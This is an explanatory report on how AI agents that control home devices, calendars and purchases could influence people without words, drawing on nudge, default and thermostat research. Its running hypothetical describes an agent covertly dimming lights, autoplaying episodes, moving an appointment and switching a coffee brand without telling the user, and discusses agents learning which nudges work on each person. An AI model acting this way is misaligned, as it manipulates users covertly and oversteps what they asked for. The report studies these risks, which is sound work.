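# Influence without words: how AI agents could steer people through their homes, feeds and schedules

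## What influence without words is, and which AI agents could exert it

An AI agent exerts influence without words when it changes what people do or want by arranging their surroundings rather than by telling them things. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, such as changing settings, buying things, making bookings and sending messages. The subject draws on behavioural economics, where researchers have studied for decades how the way options are arranged affects what people choose, and on AI safety research, where tests of influence have mostly measured how well chatbots persuade people in conversation. An agent that runs someone's thermostat, lights, feed, shopping or calendar can affect that person without any conversation, but hardly anyone has measured how much.

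### One evening

Suppose Nadia lives alone and has connected an agent to her lights, television, calendar and grocery account. At 9:40 one evening, the agent dims the living-room lamps. When the episode she is watching ends at ten, it starts the next one. While that plays, the agent moves her 8:30 dental appointment to 11:15 and reorders coffee, choosing a larger bag from a different brand. It sends her no notifications about any of this. She goes to bed at midnight, gets up late, and drinks the new coffee for a month.

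The episode and the coffee both reached Nadia as defaults, the options a person gets by doing nothing. She would have had to act to stop either. The coffee also involved selection, because the agent picked one brand out of perhaps forty and she never saw the others. Had it shown her a list, the ordering would also have influenced her choice. Moving the appointment used timing, a channel that includes both when things happen to a person and when a system asks something of them. The lamps changed the physical conditions of the room. Low light may have made her drowsy or just made the television more inviting.

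Effort is easier to miss. Nadia can stop an episode with one button, but to get the 8:30 slot back she has to ring the dentist when the practice opens and hope that nobody has taken it. When an agent makes one option take a tap and the other a phone call, it makes the first more likely. The evening as told has no clear example of the remaining channel, feedback or rewards, but an agent could use it by turning on warm hall lamps and a playlist Nadia likes whenever she heads for bed before eleven. People tend to repeat behaviour that is followed by something pleasant.

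Nadia's surroundings affect her whether or not an agent controls them, because the room has to have some level of light and the shopping list has to have some order. The agent's influence is the difference between her evening under the agent and her evening under a reference policy, meaning a fixed, neutral rule for the same devices, such as leaving the lamps as she last set them.

### Nudges, dark patterns and manipulation

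Behavioural economists have terms for some kinds of influence without words. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including which one is preset, which comes first and how much effort each takes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008). They used "nudge" to mean a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour predictably without removing options or altering prices much. A dark pattern is a design that benefits the designer by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make. User interface designer Harry Brignull coined the phrase in 2010. A common example is a subscription that people can start with a click but must phone to cancel.

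A feature can be both a nudge and a dark pattern, because "nudge" describes how a design influences people and "dark pattern" describes whose interest it serves. Autoplay is a nudge because Nadia can stop the next episode whenever she likes. If the streaming company turned it on to gain viewing hours when she would rather have been asleep, it is also a dark pattern.

These terms fit the rest of the evening less well. Moving the appointment may have removed the 8:30 option altogether, whereas a nudge by definition leaves the options in place. The lamps presented no options to arrange. Influence without words is therefore broader than choice architecture, and the large body of research on nudges applies to only part of it.

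Manipulation is the hardest of these words to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without the person noticing, but philosophers dispute the exact definition. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum emphasise that manipulation is hidden. On their account, persuasion openly offers someone reasons, and coercion openly takes away the acceptable alternatives. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, and the person does not know this and could not easily find out by trying. They also observe that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it. Light switches are a clear example.

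Nadia can see that the room has gone darker, but she may not realize that the dark is keeping her on the sofa, or that somebody meant it to. A visible action can have a hidden influence, and on this account the influence is what matters. The coffee is the clearest candidate for manipulation, because if a seller paid for the switch, Nadia could look at the bag every morning for a month without finding out. Autoplay is a weak candidate because nearly everyone knows what it is for, though it may still keep her watching.

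Critics of the hidden-influence account start from such cases. Guilt trips and nagging work on people who see what is going on, and most people would still call them manipulative. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden and looks at whether the influencer cared about showing the other person good reasons or only about getting the result. Most of the influence on Nadia that evening does badly by that standard. The standard may count too much as manipulation, though, since someone who moves the fruit bowl to the front of the counter offers no reasons either.

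All of this presupposes a manipulator with a mind, and nobody can simply look up what an AI agent intends. Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and colleagues wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) with that difficulty in view. They found that notions of manipulation depend on four features:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would raise the score on which the developer trained the system.
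- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were pursuing that change, whatever may or may not go on inside it.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of the way in which the system is changing them.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off.

Their own definition uses incentive, intent and covertness. It leaves harm out, so a system could in principle manipulate someone to that person's benefit.

Suppose the developer trained Nadia's agent partly on minutes watched, giving it a clear incentive to keep her watching. To test for intent, one could run the same agent in homes where dimming the lamps doesn't affect viewing. If it dims them there too, it probably has another reason, such as lowering the electricity bill. Covertness looks high, since Nadia received no message and would likely guess that the agent was saving energy. The harm is a short night, which is minor once but more serious if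 it recurs all winter. Someone who judged each action separately would probably consider moving her appointment a kindness, because it spares her a miserable morning, but it also reduces the consequences of staying up late.

A faulty light sensor could have dimmed the lamps to the same level and had the same effect on her bedtime, but that would not be manipulation on any of these accounts. Influence is broader than manipulation, and researchers can measure it before anyone settles which cases count as manipulation.

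### Where the steering comes from

An agent might dim Nadia's lamps for different reasons. She may have asked for this by telling it in March that she wanted to get to bed earlier. The company that operates the agent, or a seller who pays that company, may gain when she watches more or buys the bigger bag. Or training may have produced the habit by accident. If a developer rewarded the agent for drawing few corrections from users, and drowsy people leave their settings alone, the agent could learn to dim lamps even though no one at the company or in the house wanted it to.

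A user's request does not settle every question about an agent's influence. "Help me get to bed earlier" doesn't specify how hard the agent should push, and by November Nadia may have forgotten saying it, so the influence she asked for would now be covert to her. Her request also affects everyone else in the house. If Nadia had a teenage son, he would sit in the same dim room without having asked for anything.

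When an operator or seller is behind the steering, someone knows about it, and an investigator could find documents or payments. Steering that comes out of training leaves no such evidence. The incentive is still there, and the agent may act as if it were pursuing it, but the influence is hidden from the developer as well as from Nadia.

In practice, it is hard to tell these origins apart. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty experts from universities, industry and government tried to anticipate the problems agents will bring. One theme was responsibility. A single agent may combine a model from one company, orchestration software from another, plugins, a memory of the user, and third-party services. The agent also plans and revises over many steps, which makes it harder to say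 who controlled a given decision. A person supervising the agent may see only the final output, even if the step that mattered was an earlier tool call, and another firm may hold the log.

Nadia's coffee is a small example of this. The model may have been biased towards the brand, the grocer's software may have put it first, or a stored note that she "likes strong coffee" may have tipped the choice, and she can't tell which from the bag she receives. Jenkins and colleagues also describe a financial agent that ends up treating poorer customers worse because its optimisation criteria favour profitability, though nobody intended to discriminate. In that case the operator's interest and an accident of training overlap, and it may not be meaningful to separate them. The workshop's conclusions are expert judgements about future risks and don't measure how often such things happen.

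### What agents can operate in late 2026

Company documentation and press reports show which of Nadia's devices and accounts an agent could control, but not how that control would affect residents.

The clearest case is Google Home, Google's system for controlling household devices. On 16 September 2026, Google announced Home MCP, which lets outside AI agents read and control a home through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that AI systems use to call external tools. Li (2026) reported the same day, in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*, that any agent that supports the protocol can connect, including Hermes, OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude and Google's own Antigravity.

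A connected agent can access every device in the home, from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, and each device's event history, according to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026). Google's early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras, so that a parent could ask what the children did after school and get the clips. They had agents use device records to count a week's laundry loads or add up the hours lights had been on. An agent could also announce through a speaker that it had finished a task, or build a custom dashboard to replace the Google Home app's interface.

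The dashboard's layout matters because residents would use its controls to overrule the agent. Whoever designs the layout decides which controls come first and which take four taps to find.

Google does not let agents unlock doors, and it limits early access to subscribers in the United States, in English, on a plan that costs $20 a month. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* that these subscribers would get access over the weeks after the announcement. To connect an agent, users create a project on Google's cloud platform and configure credentials by hand, or ask the agent to do it, as Google suggests. As Constantin notes, Google's developer documentation warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

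Google is similarly careful about its own assistant, Gemini. It tells users that home controls through Gemini are for convenience only, that they should not rely on them where a failure could injure someone, and that Gemini will not unlock a door for them. These are sensible rules against burglary and accidents, but they still allow Gemini to dim a lamp.

Google's *Commissioning API*, a page for app developers, gives more detail on what software can do in a Google home. The triggers it lists include motion in a room, whether anyone is at home, the time of day, and the temperature, humidity and light level. The actions include setting brightness, setting temperature, and playing or pausing media. These cover Nadia's lamps, her next episode and everything the hall reward would need.

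Outside apps get access to a Google home through a consent screen. Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* explains that a resident can allow or refuse each type of device, and can choose device by device for sensitive types such as locks. An app with access can create, schedule and delete automations, which are rules that run on their own, and the Google Home app lists these under the name of the app that made them. By default, tapping "Allow" also links the app to future devices of the same types, so a bulb that Nadia buys next year comes under the app's control unless she objects. The page covers outside apps generally, and Home MCP may differ in its details.

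Google also sells a home agent, Ask Home, which is a feature of the Google Home app. According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, it controls devices, answers questions about the home's history, creates automations and remembers a household's preferences. Google is rolling it out in six countries, including the United Kingdom and Australia.

Other makers are moving the same way. Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, has an integration that lets AI apps such as ChatGPT and Claude control devices and see the current state of a home (Home Assistant, *Model Context Protocol*). *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports references to an "Agentic Home" in Samsung's SmartThings app. It would suggest automations, merge several routines into one and cut energy bills, and Samsung may let in outside agents such as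 ChatGPT Codex. These references are evidence of testing, and Samsung could still drop any of the features.

None of these systems would affect Nadia's dentist appointment or her coffee. That would take a personal agent with access to her accounts, and such agents were consumer products by December 2026. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Meta has a rival agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at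 heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). This is only a loose upper bound on how many people let Muse arrange their days, because setting up an account doesn't mean handing over a calendar. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) describes people using agents to get dinner reservations, plan trips and organise their inboxes.

An American subscriber who gave one agent both kinds of access could have something close to Nadia's evening now.

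### How reliably agents carry out household tasks

An agent that often makes mistakes with household devices would be bad at using them to steer people. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, gives a fair idea of how well agents control such devices. Its 1,100 tasks take place in simulated homes that range from small flats, with five or six devices on average, to a building with 31 rooms and 135 devices. In tasks that involve changing the state of devices, the agent passes only if the simulator confirms that the target devices ended up as required and that the agent left the irrelevant ones alone.

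The researchers tested 13 models, each in two set-ups. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average score, 85.2%, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 56.5% in the better of its two runs. The top score on single, explicit commands was 95.3%. The models did much worse at scheduling automations, such as a rule that turns on the hallway and staircase lights at a given brightness whenever someone moves in certain rooms. No model scored above 70.7% on these tasks. All these models are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, so today's agents very probably do better.

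This weakness is awkward because influence through a home would build up mostly through automations, which can run every evening without anyone asking again. A faulty rule changes the room just as a correct one does, although errors will tend to vary in direction, while steering pushes consistently in one.

The more a request leaves open, the more the outcome depends on the agent's own tendencies, wherever those came from. In one *SMH-Bench* task, a resident complains that the dining room "feels like a steamer", and the agent must either find a suitable way to cool the room or ask what the person wants. Two agents could both pass, one by opening a window and the other by running the air conditioning all night. Scores on tasks with vague requests ranged from 44.7% to 92.0%, depending on the model and the set-up. The simulator tracks rooms, devices and settings, but it has no residents whose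 behaviour could change in response.

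## Retirement saving: how much a default changes, and what nudges do on average

Nadia's next episode started because she did nothing to stop it. Economists have studied this kind of influence most closely in workplace pensions, where large employers changed the default for thousands of new workers at a time and kept records. All of this research is behavioural science about choices that employers, governments and researchers, rather than AI agents, arranged in one way and then mostly left alone.

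### Enrolling workers unless they object

A 401(k) plan is an American retirement account offered through an employer. The worker pays in a share of each pay cheque, and the employer often adds money, called a match. Traditionally, workers had to sign up themselves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up, usually at 3% to 6% of pay, and they can change the rate or stop.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review 25 years of their research in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. At the large company in their 2001 study, automatic enrolment raised the share of recent hires in the plan from 37% to 86%. At other large employers, it raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring and by 31 to 34 points after three years. The gap narrows because, where workers have to sign up themselves, a few more do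 so each month.

The default also affected how much people saved. One company enrolled new workers at 3% of pay and later switched to 6%. Between 15 and 24 months after hiring, the share of workers contributing 3% was 28% under the 3% default and 4% under the 6% default. The share contributing 6% rose from 24% to 49%. Employer matching seems to have mattered less than the default. When an employer with automatic enrolment stopped matching contributions, participation fell by 8 percentage points.

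Many workers already wanted to save more. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68% said they were saving too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and 3% went on to do so. For people like these, the default matched what they already intended. A default that conflicts with what people want may have a much smaller effect.

### What is left after several years

Participation is an early measure, and it makes defaults look rather better than they are. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimated their effect on how much money workers have, which is what matters in retirement. The study covered nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both between 2005 and 2011. An automatic increase raises a worker's contribution by 1% of pay each year, up to a cap, unless the worker declines. The firms applied the new rules only to new hires,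 so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

For each worker, they rebuilt the account month by month as if investments always returned 5% a year:

b(t) = 1.05^(1/12) × b(t−1) + c(t) × (1 + m(t) × v) / 12

Here b is the balance as a share of annual salary, c is the worker's contribution rate, m is the employer's match, and v is the part of the match that the worker keeps after leaving the firm. The researchers subtracted withdrawals, then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance with no match and no withdrawals. The policy's effect is the difference in that rate between the later and earlier hires. The method assumes that workers who leave join a firm with the same plan and behave as they did before.

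Automatic enrolment raised the saving rate by 0.6% of income at the four firms that introduced it alone. Adding automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment raised it by 0.2% at two firms, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8% at three. An earlier draft put the effect of automatic increases at 0.3%, the figure in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024).

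At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, Beshears and colleagues estimate that it raised saving by 2.2% of income, based on the first year after hiring. Using five years of data lowers the estimate to 1.8%, because workers without automatic enrolment gradually catch up. It falls to 1.5% after allowing for workers who leave before they are entitled to keep the whole employer match. Withdrawals account for more than half of the total drop, bringing the estimate down to 0.6%.

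Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of the workers left within five years, and they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts when they did. Automatic enrolment mostly affects people who are not very motivated to save, and it leaves more of them with small balances, which are the most likely to be cashed out. If a departing worker had less than $1,000, the employer could close the account without asking and send a cheque.

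Another problem with automatic increases was that most people refused them. Across 21 plans, an average of 43% of workers accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Earlier researchers had estimated acceptance at 85%, but mostly by counting people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due, without seeing whether it went ahead. Many workers who accepted would have raised their contributions anyway.

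The estimates come from only nine firms, and the one for automatic increases is especially uncertain. At plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, 60% to 63% of workers accept automatic increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance that high, and that none of the extra increases would have happened otherwise, the estimated effect of automatic increases alone rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of income.

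Some of the extra saving also comes from borrowing. Britain made automatic enrolment compulsory for employers and randomly assigned start dates to those with fewer than 30 staff. Beshears and colleagues estimate that each month of enrolment at these small employers added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt such as credit cards.

A default can therefore have a strong effect on the setting it controls but a weak one on the person's finances, because people adjust elsewhere. Nadia could similarly make up for late nights of autoplay by switching off early on others. A researcher who only counted autoplayed episodes would then overestimate autoplay's effect on her sleep, and would need to measure the sleep itself. But an employer controls only one account and usually loses its influence when the worker leaves, whereas a personal agent could follow Nadia between jobs and flats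 and set up its defaults again each time.

### Why people keep the default

People might stick with a default because they take it as advice, find switching a hassle, forget about it, find it tiring to work out a better option, or keep putting the decision off. The reason matters to anyone designing an agent, because an override button would make switching easier but would do little for someone who finds it too tiring to work out what she wants.

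Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* They gave savings accounts to 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which paid its staff through their phones. The researchers randomly set the default contribution to 5% of salary for half the employees and nothing for the other half. They also randomly assigned each employee a match of 0%, 25% or 50% on whatever they saved for six months. Employees could choose any rate up to 10% by telling the personnel department in person or by phone, email or text.

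After two months, 28% of employees whose default contribution was zero were saving, compared with 68% of those whose default was 5%. Among employees offered no match, the 5% default raised participation from 1% to 48%. A 50% match, which adds half again to whatever a person saves, raised it to 57% without that default, so the two had roughly the same effect.

Advice from the employer can't explain this result, because employees knew that a lottery had set their rate. Only six people actively chose 5%, and most of those who opted in went straight to 10%. Switching was also easy, taking only a call or a message. Forgetfulness explained little, because when the researchers texted some employees their current rate and the number to call to change it, only 6 of 224 switched.

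A phone consultation worked better. A member of the personnel department offered to go through the employee's options, work out the payout at different saving rates, and make any change on the spot. Of the 469 employees due to get this offer, 54 (11.5%) switched, and 47 of those had asked for help with the calculations. They may already have been thinking of switching, but the pattern fits the idea that the mental effort of deciding had held them back.

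The researchers' other explanation is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate burdens and rewards. In their model, a person who switches today gets βv − c. The reward v comes later, so she multiplies it by β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias. The effort of deciding, c, counts in full because it comes today. If she switches next month, she discounts both the reward and the effort, because both are in the future.

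Suppose β is 0.7, the effort of acting is 20, and the reward is 100 if she acts now or 95 if she waits a month. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (95 − 20) = 52.5, so she waits, intending to act next month. The next month she faces much the same choice and waits again. Someone without present bias would compare 80 with 75 and act at once. Even with present bias, she would act at once if the effort were only 5, because acting would then be worth 65 and waiting 63. In this model, an agent that makes a decision a little more tiring could keep someone at a default for months.

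Present bias predicted which Roshan employees kept their default, though not strongly. The researchers measured it with real payments, and employees near the least present-biased end of the range were 9 percentage points less likely to keep their default than those near the most present-biased end. This is only a correlation. The evidence on mental effort is somewhat better because the researchers randomised who was offered a consultation.

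The default also seems to have changed what people wanted. After the six months, the researchers removed the matches and asked everyone to make a fresh choice with no default. Half of the employees who had started at 5% chose to keep saving, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. The 5% group also rated saving as slightly more important. They may simply have learned that they could afford it, which would be a good reason to change their minds. But people could also learn things from an agent's default that they would not have wanted to learn. Nadia, for example, might come to prefer the new coffee after drinking it for a month.

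### The dispute over the average nudge

Automatic enrolment is an unusually powerful nudge, so researchers have also tried to estimate the average effect of nudges. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. If the outcome follows a bell curve, that would put the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged.

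The average reported effect of nudges depends on which results journals publish. If twenty teams test a useless nudge on small groups, one or two will probably get an impressive result by luck, and journals are most likely to publish those. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so when the small studies in a field report much bigger effects than the large ones, some failed studies probably went unpublished.

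Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method averages the estimates of several models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Some of the models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published. Others extrapolate the trend from small studies to large ones to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. They ran the analysis on all the results and again on only the most precise result from each study.

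| Kind of nudge | Before correction (d) | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as telling people what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For nudges as a whole, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero average, which leaves the question open. The title of their paper is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that nudges fail. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information nudges and fairly strong for assistance. It was inconclusive for structure, the category closest to what an agent does when it sets a default or moves an option down a list.

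In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), Szaszi, Higney and colleagues tried three other corrections on the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were more interested in how widely the results varied. If publication bias was severe, 95% of the effects would fall within about 1.00 either side of an average of 0.08, ranging from very harmful to very helpful. Some of that variation may come from publication bias. They named defaults as one of the few nudges that people can expect to work consistently.

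Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, think the average effect under debate is meaningless. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the studies behind some of the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta on days when the portions were bigger. The scientist who ran that study told them it had nothing to do with nudging. The lowest, d = −0.24, came from an online experiment in which people chose fewer vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them in a separate section. Averaging the two gives d = 1.42, which is no use for predicting the effect of either change.

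They also found a study in which researchers randomly chose which of 46 teenagers would get texts about going to bed on time. Overall, the texts made no detectable difference to sleep. Among the 20 white students, those who got the texts slept longer, and the meta-analysis included only that result. Someone designing a bedtime agent for Nadia could easily be misled by it.

Simmons and colleagues are just as sceptical of the corrections. For the average to be zero, nudges that backfire would have to cancel out the ones that work, which they find implausible when defaults have such large effects. They add that publication bias can also make the published average too low, since researchers may not test a nudge whose effect is obvious.

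Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* also examines whether nudges often backfire. Of the published results, 91% are positive. The models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if most published effects are small and positive, the models infer a matching set of unpublished negative ones. The published results alone can't show whether this is right or whether most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. In the post's estimates, true effects in the intended direction average 0.26 with the model that Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 with a model like one of those in the other re-analysis.

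Those figures need care as well, because any set of effects that varies around zero has a positive half, and the average of that half is always positive. That average indicates how much nudges matter when they work, but not how likely the next one is to work.

Averaging over more similar nudges would answer part of the Data Colada objection, but the average effect can still disappear. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies that tried to improve people's health by telling them how others behave, and its small average effect disappeared after correction. In energy and climate policy, a re-analysis listed by New Economics Papers (2025) attributes the average benefit of behavioural interventions on households to publication bias, though it allows that some specific interventions may work.

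Two larger syntheses from 2025 have not settled how much nudges do on average. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials and more than 9 million people. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. The interventions included financial incentives and training as well as nudges, so neither figure estimates the effect of nudges alone.

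The other synthesis, *Assessing Nudge Impact* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), does concern nudges. It pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average effect was 0.27. One correction for publication bias put it at 0.29, and another, for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, put it at 0.004. The same data support a modest effect or none, depending on the correction. Hu and colleagues warn that such corrections can overcorrect, and that their synthesis inherits the faults of the meta-analyses in it, only three of which had registered their plans in advance. Nudges that alter the structure of a decision again had the highest average effect, 0.40, but the difference from other kinds was not statistically reliable.

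### Trials that nobody could leave in a drawer

A better way to deal with publication bias is to use a set of trials that includes the failures. Several governments have nudge units, teams that test small changes to letters, forms and websites. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared every trial run by two of the largest such units in the United States, 126 trials covering 23 million people, with nudge trials from academic journals.

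In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the intended thing by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8% of the starting level (roughly from 17.5% to 19% of people). DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which is worse when trials are small, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

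The 1.4-point figure is probably the best single estimate of what an ordinary nudge does when an organisation uses it on the public, but, as Choi and colleagues point out, it leaves out nudges that change a default. An agent's reminders and menu wording may therefore resemble the nudges it covers, while its presets may not. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) also objects to the 8.7-point average because it mixes unlike studies.

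A small average effect can still change what many people do. If a company's agent has 10 million users and moves 1.4% of them to a different brand of coffee, 140,000 people will have switched, and none of them would have much reason to notice.

### One nudge for everyone

Nearly all these studies tested a single, fixed nudge on everyone in the group. An agent could choose a different nudge for each person, see what happened, and try something else the following week.

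A uniform default can lead some people to save more and others to save less. At Roshan, the 5% default raised participation by 29 points even among employees with a 50% match, but it raised their average contribution by only 0.6% of salary, a difference that could be due to chance. The default probably brought in people who would have saved nothing, but kept others at 5% who would have chosen 10%. An employer who wanted the most saving could have done better by giving each group its own default, and an agent with a few months of bank records might be able to tell the groups apart.

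Replication Index reports that the model with an average effect of 0.04 also implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Suppose that an agent had five nudges available for Nadia, drawn at random from a bell curve with that average and spread, and could find out which worked best on her. The expected effect of the best one would be about 0.39, so selection alone would bring the effect close to the original average estimate of 0.43.

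That calculation overstates how well the agent would do. The studies behind the spread differed in their people and outcomes as well as their nudges, and nobody knows how much the effects of different nudges vary for a single person. Nadia also goes to bed late for many reasons unrelated to her lamps, so the agent's evidence would be noisy, and it might settle on a nudge that looked effective only by chance.

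People may also respond less as nudges are repeated. Fewer workers accepted each successive automatic increase in their pension contributions. Conti and colleagues cite evidence that telling people about a nudge makes little difference to whether it works, and that whether they already wanted the option matters more. If so, telling Nadia that the agent had dimmed the lamps might not protect her much. An agent would find it easier to keep her watching a series she enjoys than to interest her in one she doesn't, and over several months it could learn which of her wishes it could most easily use to influence her.

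The pension and nudge-unit trials can't show how much more an AI agent could influence people by learning from each person's responses, because the employers and officials in those trials didn't adjust their nudges in this way. Researchers have tested software that does adjust, in a laboratory game where it used rewards to steer people's choices.

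## Thermostats: changing the physical conditions of a home

A thermostat changes the temperature of a room within hours for everyone in it, including people who have never touched the controls, whereas a pension default affects one person's pay and may not be felt for decades. Thermostats are the best-studied household devices that act on people's behalf, partly because modern ones record every setting change. The evidence comes from behavioural experiments on defaults and trials of commercial thermostats that follow schedules or fixed rules, not from AI agents.

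### Lower defaults in offices and student rooms

A thermostat heats or cools a room towards a chosen temperature, called the setpoint. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised experiment in an office building of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They changed the default setpoints one winter and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks.

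Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. The researchers attributed 65% of this, or about 0.25°C, to the office occupants' behaviour. The rest probably came from the equipment, which capped how high anyone could set the heat. Cutting the default by 1°C reduced the chosen settings more than cutting it by 2°C did, and people who had often adjusted their thermostats beforehand were less affected. Both findings make sense if people adjust the thermostat only when the room leaves the range of temperatures they tolerate. The working-paper version found no evidence that people in shared offices responded differently, as they might if politeness kept them from touching the controls.

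In a larger experiment at the University of Delaware in autumn 2024, Nelson-Poteet (2025) studied 566 student rooms in five residence halls for a master's thesis, *Nudgeable, to a Degree*. The equipment in each room started heating below 72°F (22°C) and cooling above 75°F (24°C). Residents could move both limits up or down by up to 3°F (1.7°C), and university staff could do the same remotely.

Staff reset the rooms to a new default temperature at about six in the morning, every weekday in some groups and twice a week in others. Some groups started at the coolest setting, 3°F below normal, while in others the default dropped one degree a week. By the fourth week, the coolest setting was the default for all four groups. The university told residents about the experiment only after it had ended.

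In that fourth week, between 78% and 86% of the rooms in each group stayed at the default the whole time. Staff then stopped resetting the thermostats, and two weeks later more than three-quarters of the rooms in every group still stayed at the default all week.

These figures exaggerate the default's effect. Residents in a comparison group, whose thermostats staff had reset to normal just once, turned them down by an average of 1.7°F, so many students liked cool rooms. Compared with that group, the defaults lowered settings by 1.0°F to 1.5°F in the fourth week. The default was also the coolest setting available, so anyone who wanted a colder room would also have left the thermostat there.

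Room temperatures fell less than the thermostat settings did. Most rooms cooled to about 71°F and then hardly any further, even when the thermostat allowed it. Students therefore had little cold to object to, which may be why the sudden change met no more resistance than the gradual one, unlike the larger change in the OECD offices.

### Why an unchanged setting is not consent

After the Delaware experiment, 235 of the 1,147 students in the halls completed a survey. Of these, 24% had not known how to adjust the thermostat in their room, and 27% thought it wasn't working properly. Another 37% had used it but couldn't tell whether it worked. Staff checked all the rooms and found no broken thermostats.

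Students could easily conclude that their thermostats didn't work. The equipment runs only when the room gets too warm or too cool for the current limits, so a resident can change the setting and feel nothing happen. One respondent to an earlier survey tried the thermostat once, decided it didn't work, and never used it again. The resets may have strengthened this impression, because a student who turned up the heat on Monday evening could find it turned down again on Tuesday. In rooms with resets, 30% of respondents thought their thermostat was not working, compared with 21% in the comparison group, but with so few responses the difference could be due to chance.

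To consent to a temperature, a person must know that she could have a different one and how to get it. The thermostat's record shows only that nobody changed the setting. A student might leave it alone because she likes the cold, but she might also think the thermostat is broken, want the room colder than it will go, or be putting up with the cold for her roommate's sake. Of the 235 respondents, 156 said that other people's comfort affected whether they adjusted the temperature in their rooms. An agent that treated every untouched setting as approval would be right only about the student who likes the cold.

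Many residents did not know that anyone was influencing them. Half of the respondents in rooms with changed defaults believed that their room had been part of the experiment, but so did 35% of the comparison group. When asked whether the study had tried to manipulate them, 14.5% agreed and 57% disagreed. These answers are mildly reassuring about how people felt afterwards, but they are weaker evidence about whether the influence was acceptable, since many people were judging something they had not noticed at the time.

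People can also object without touching the thermostat. When the university tried out the experiment the previous spring, so many students complained to the maintenance department during a spell of warm weather that the researchers abandoned the trial after a week. A system that learned only from thermostat settings would have missed those complaints.

### Automation that people mostly left alone

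Staff in Delaware chose one default for each group of rooms, but a commercial thermostat can start from each household's own schedule and change it every day. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested such a feature with the Canadian thermostat company Ecobee in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at certain hours. In summer, the most expensive period is 11 am to 5 pm on weekdays.

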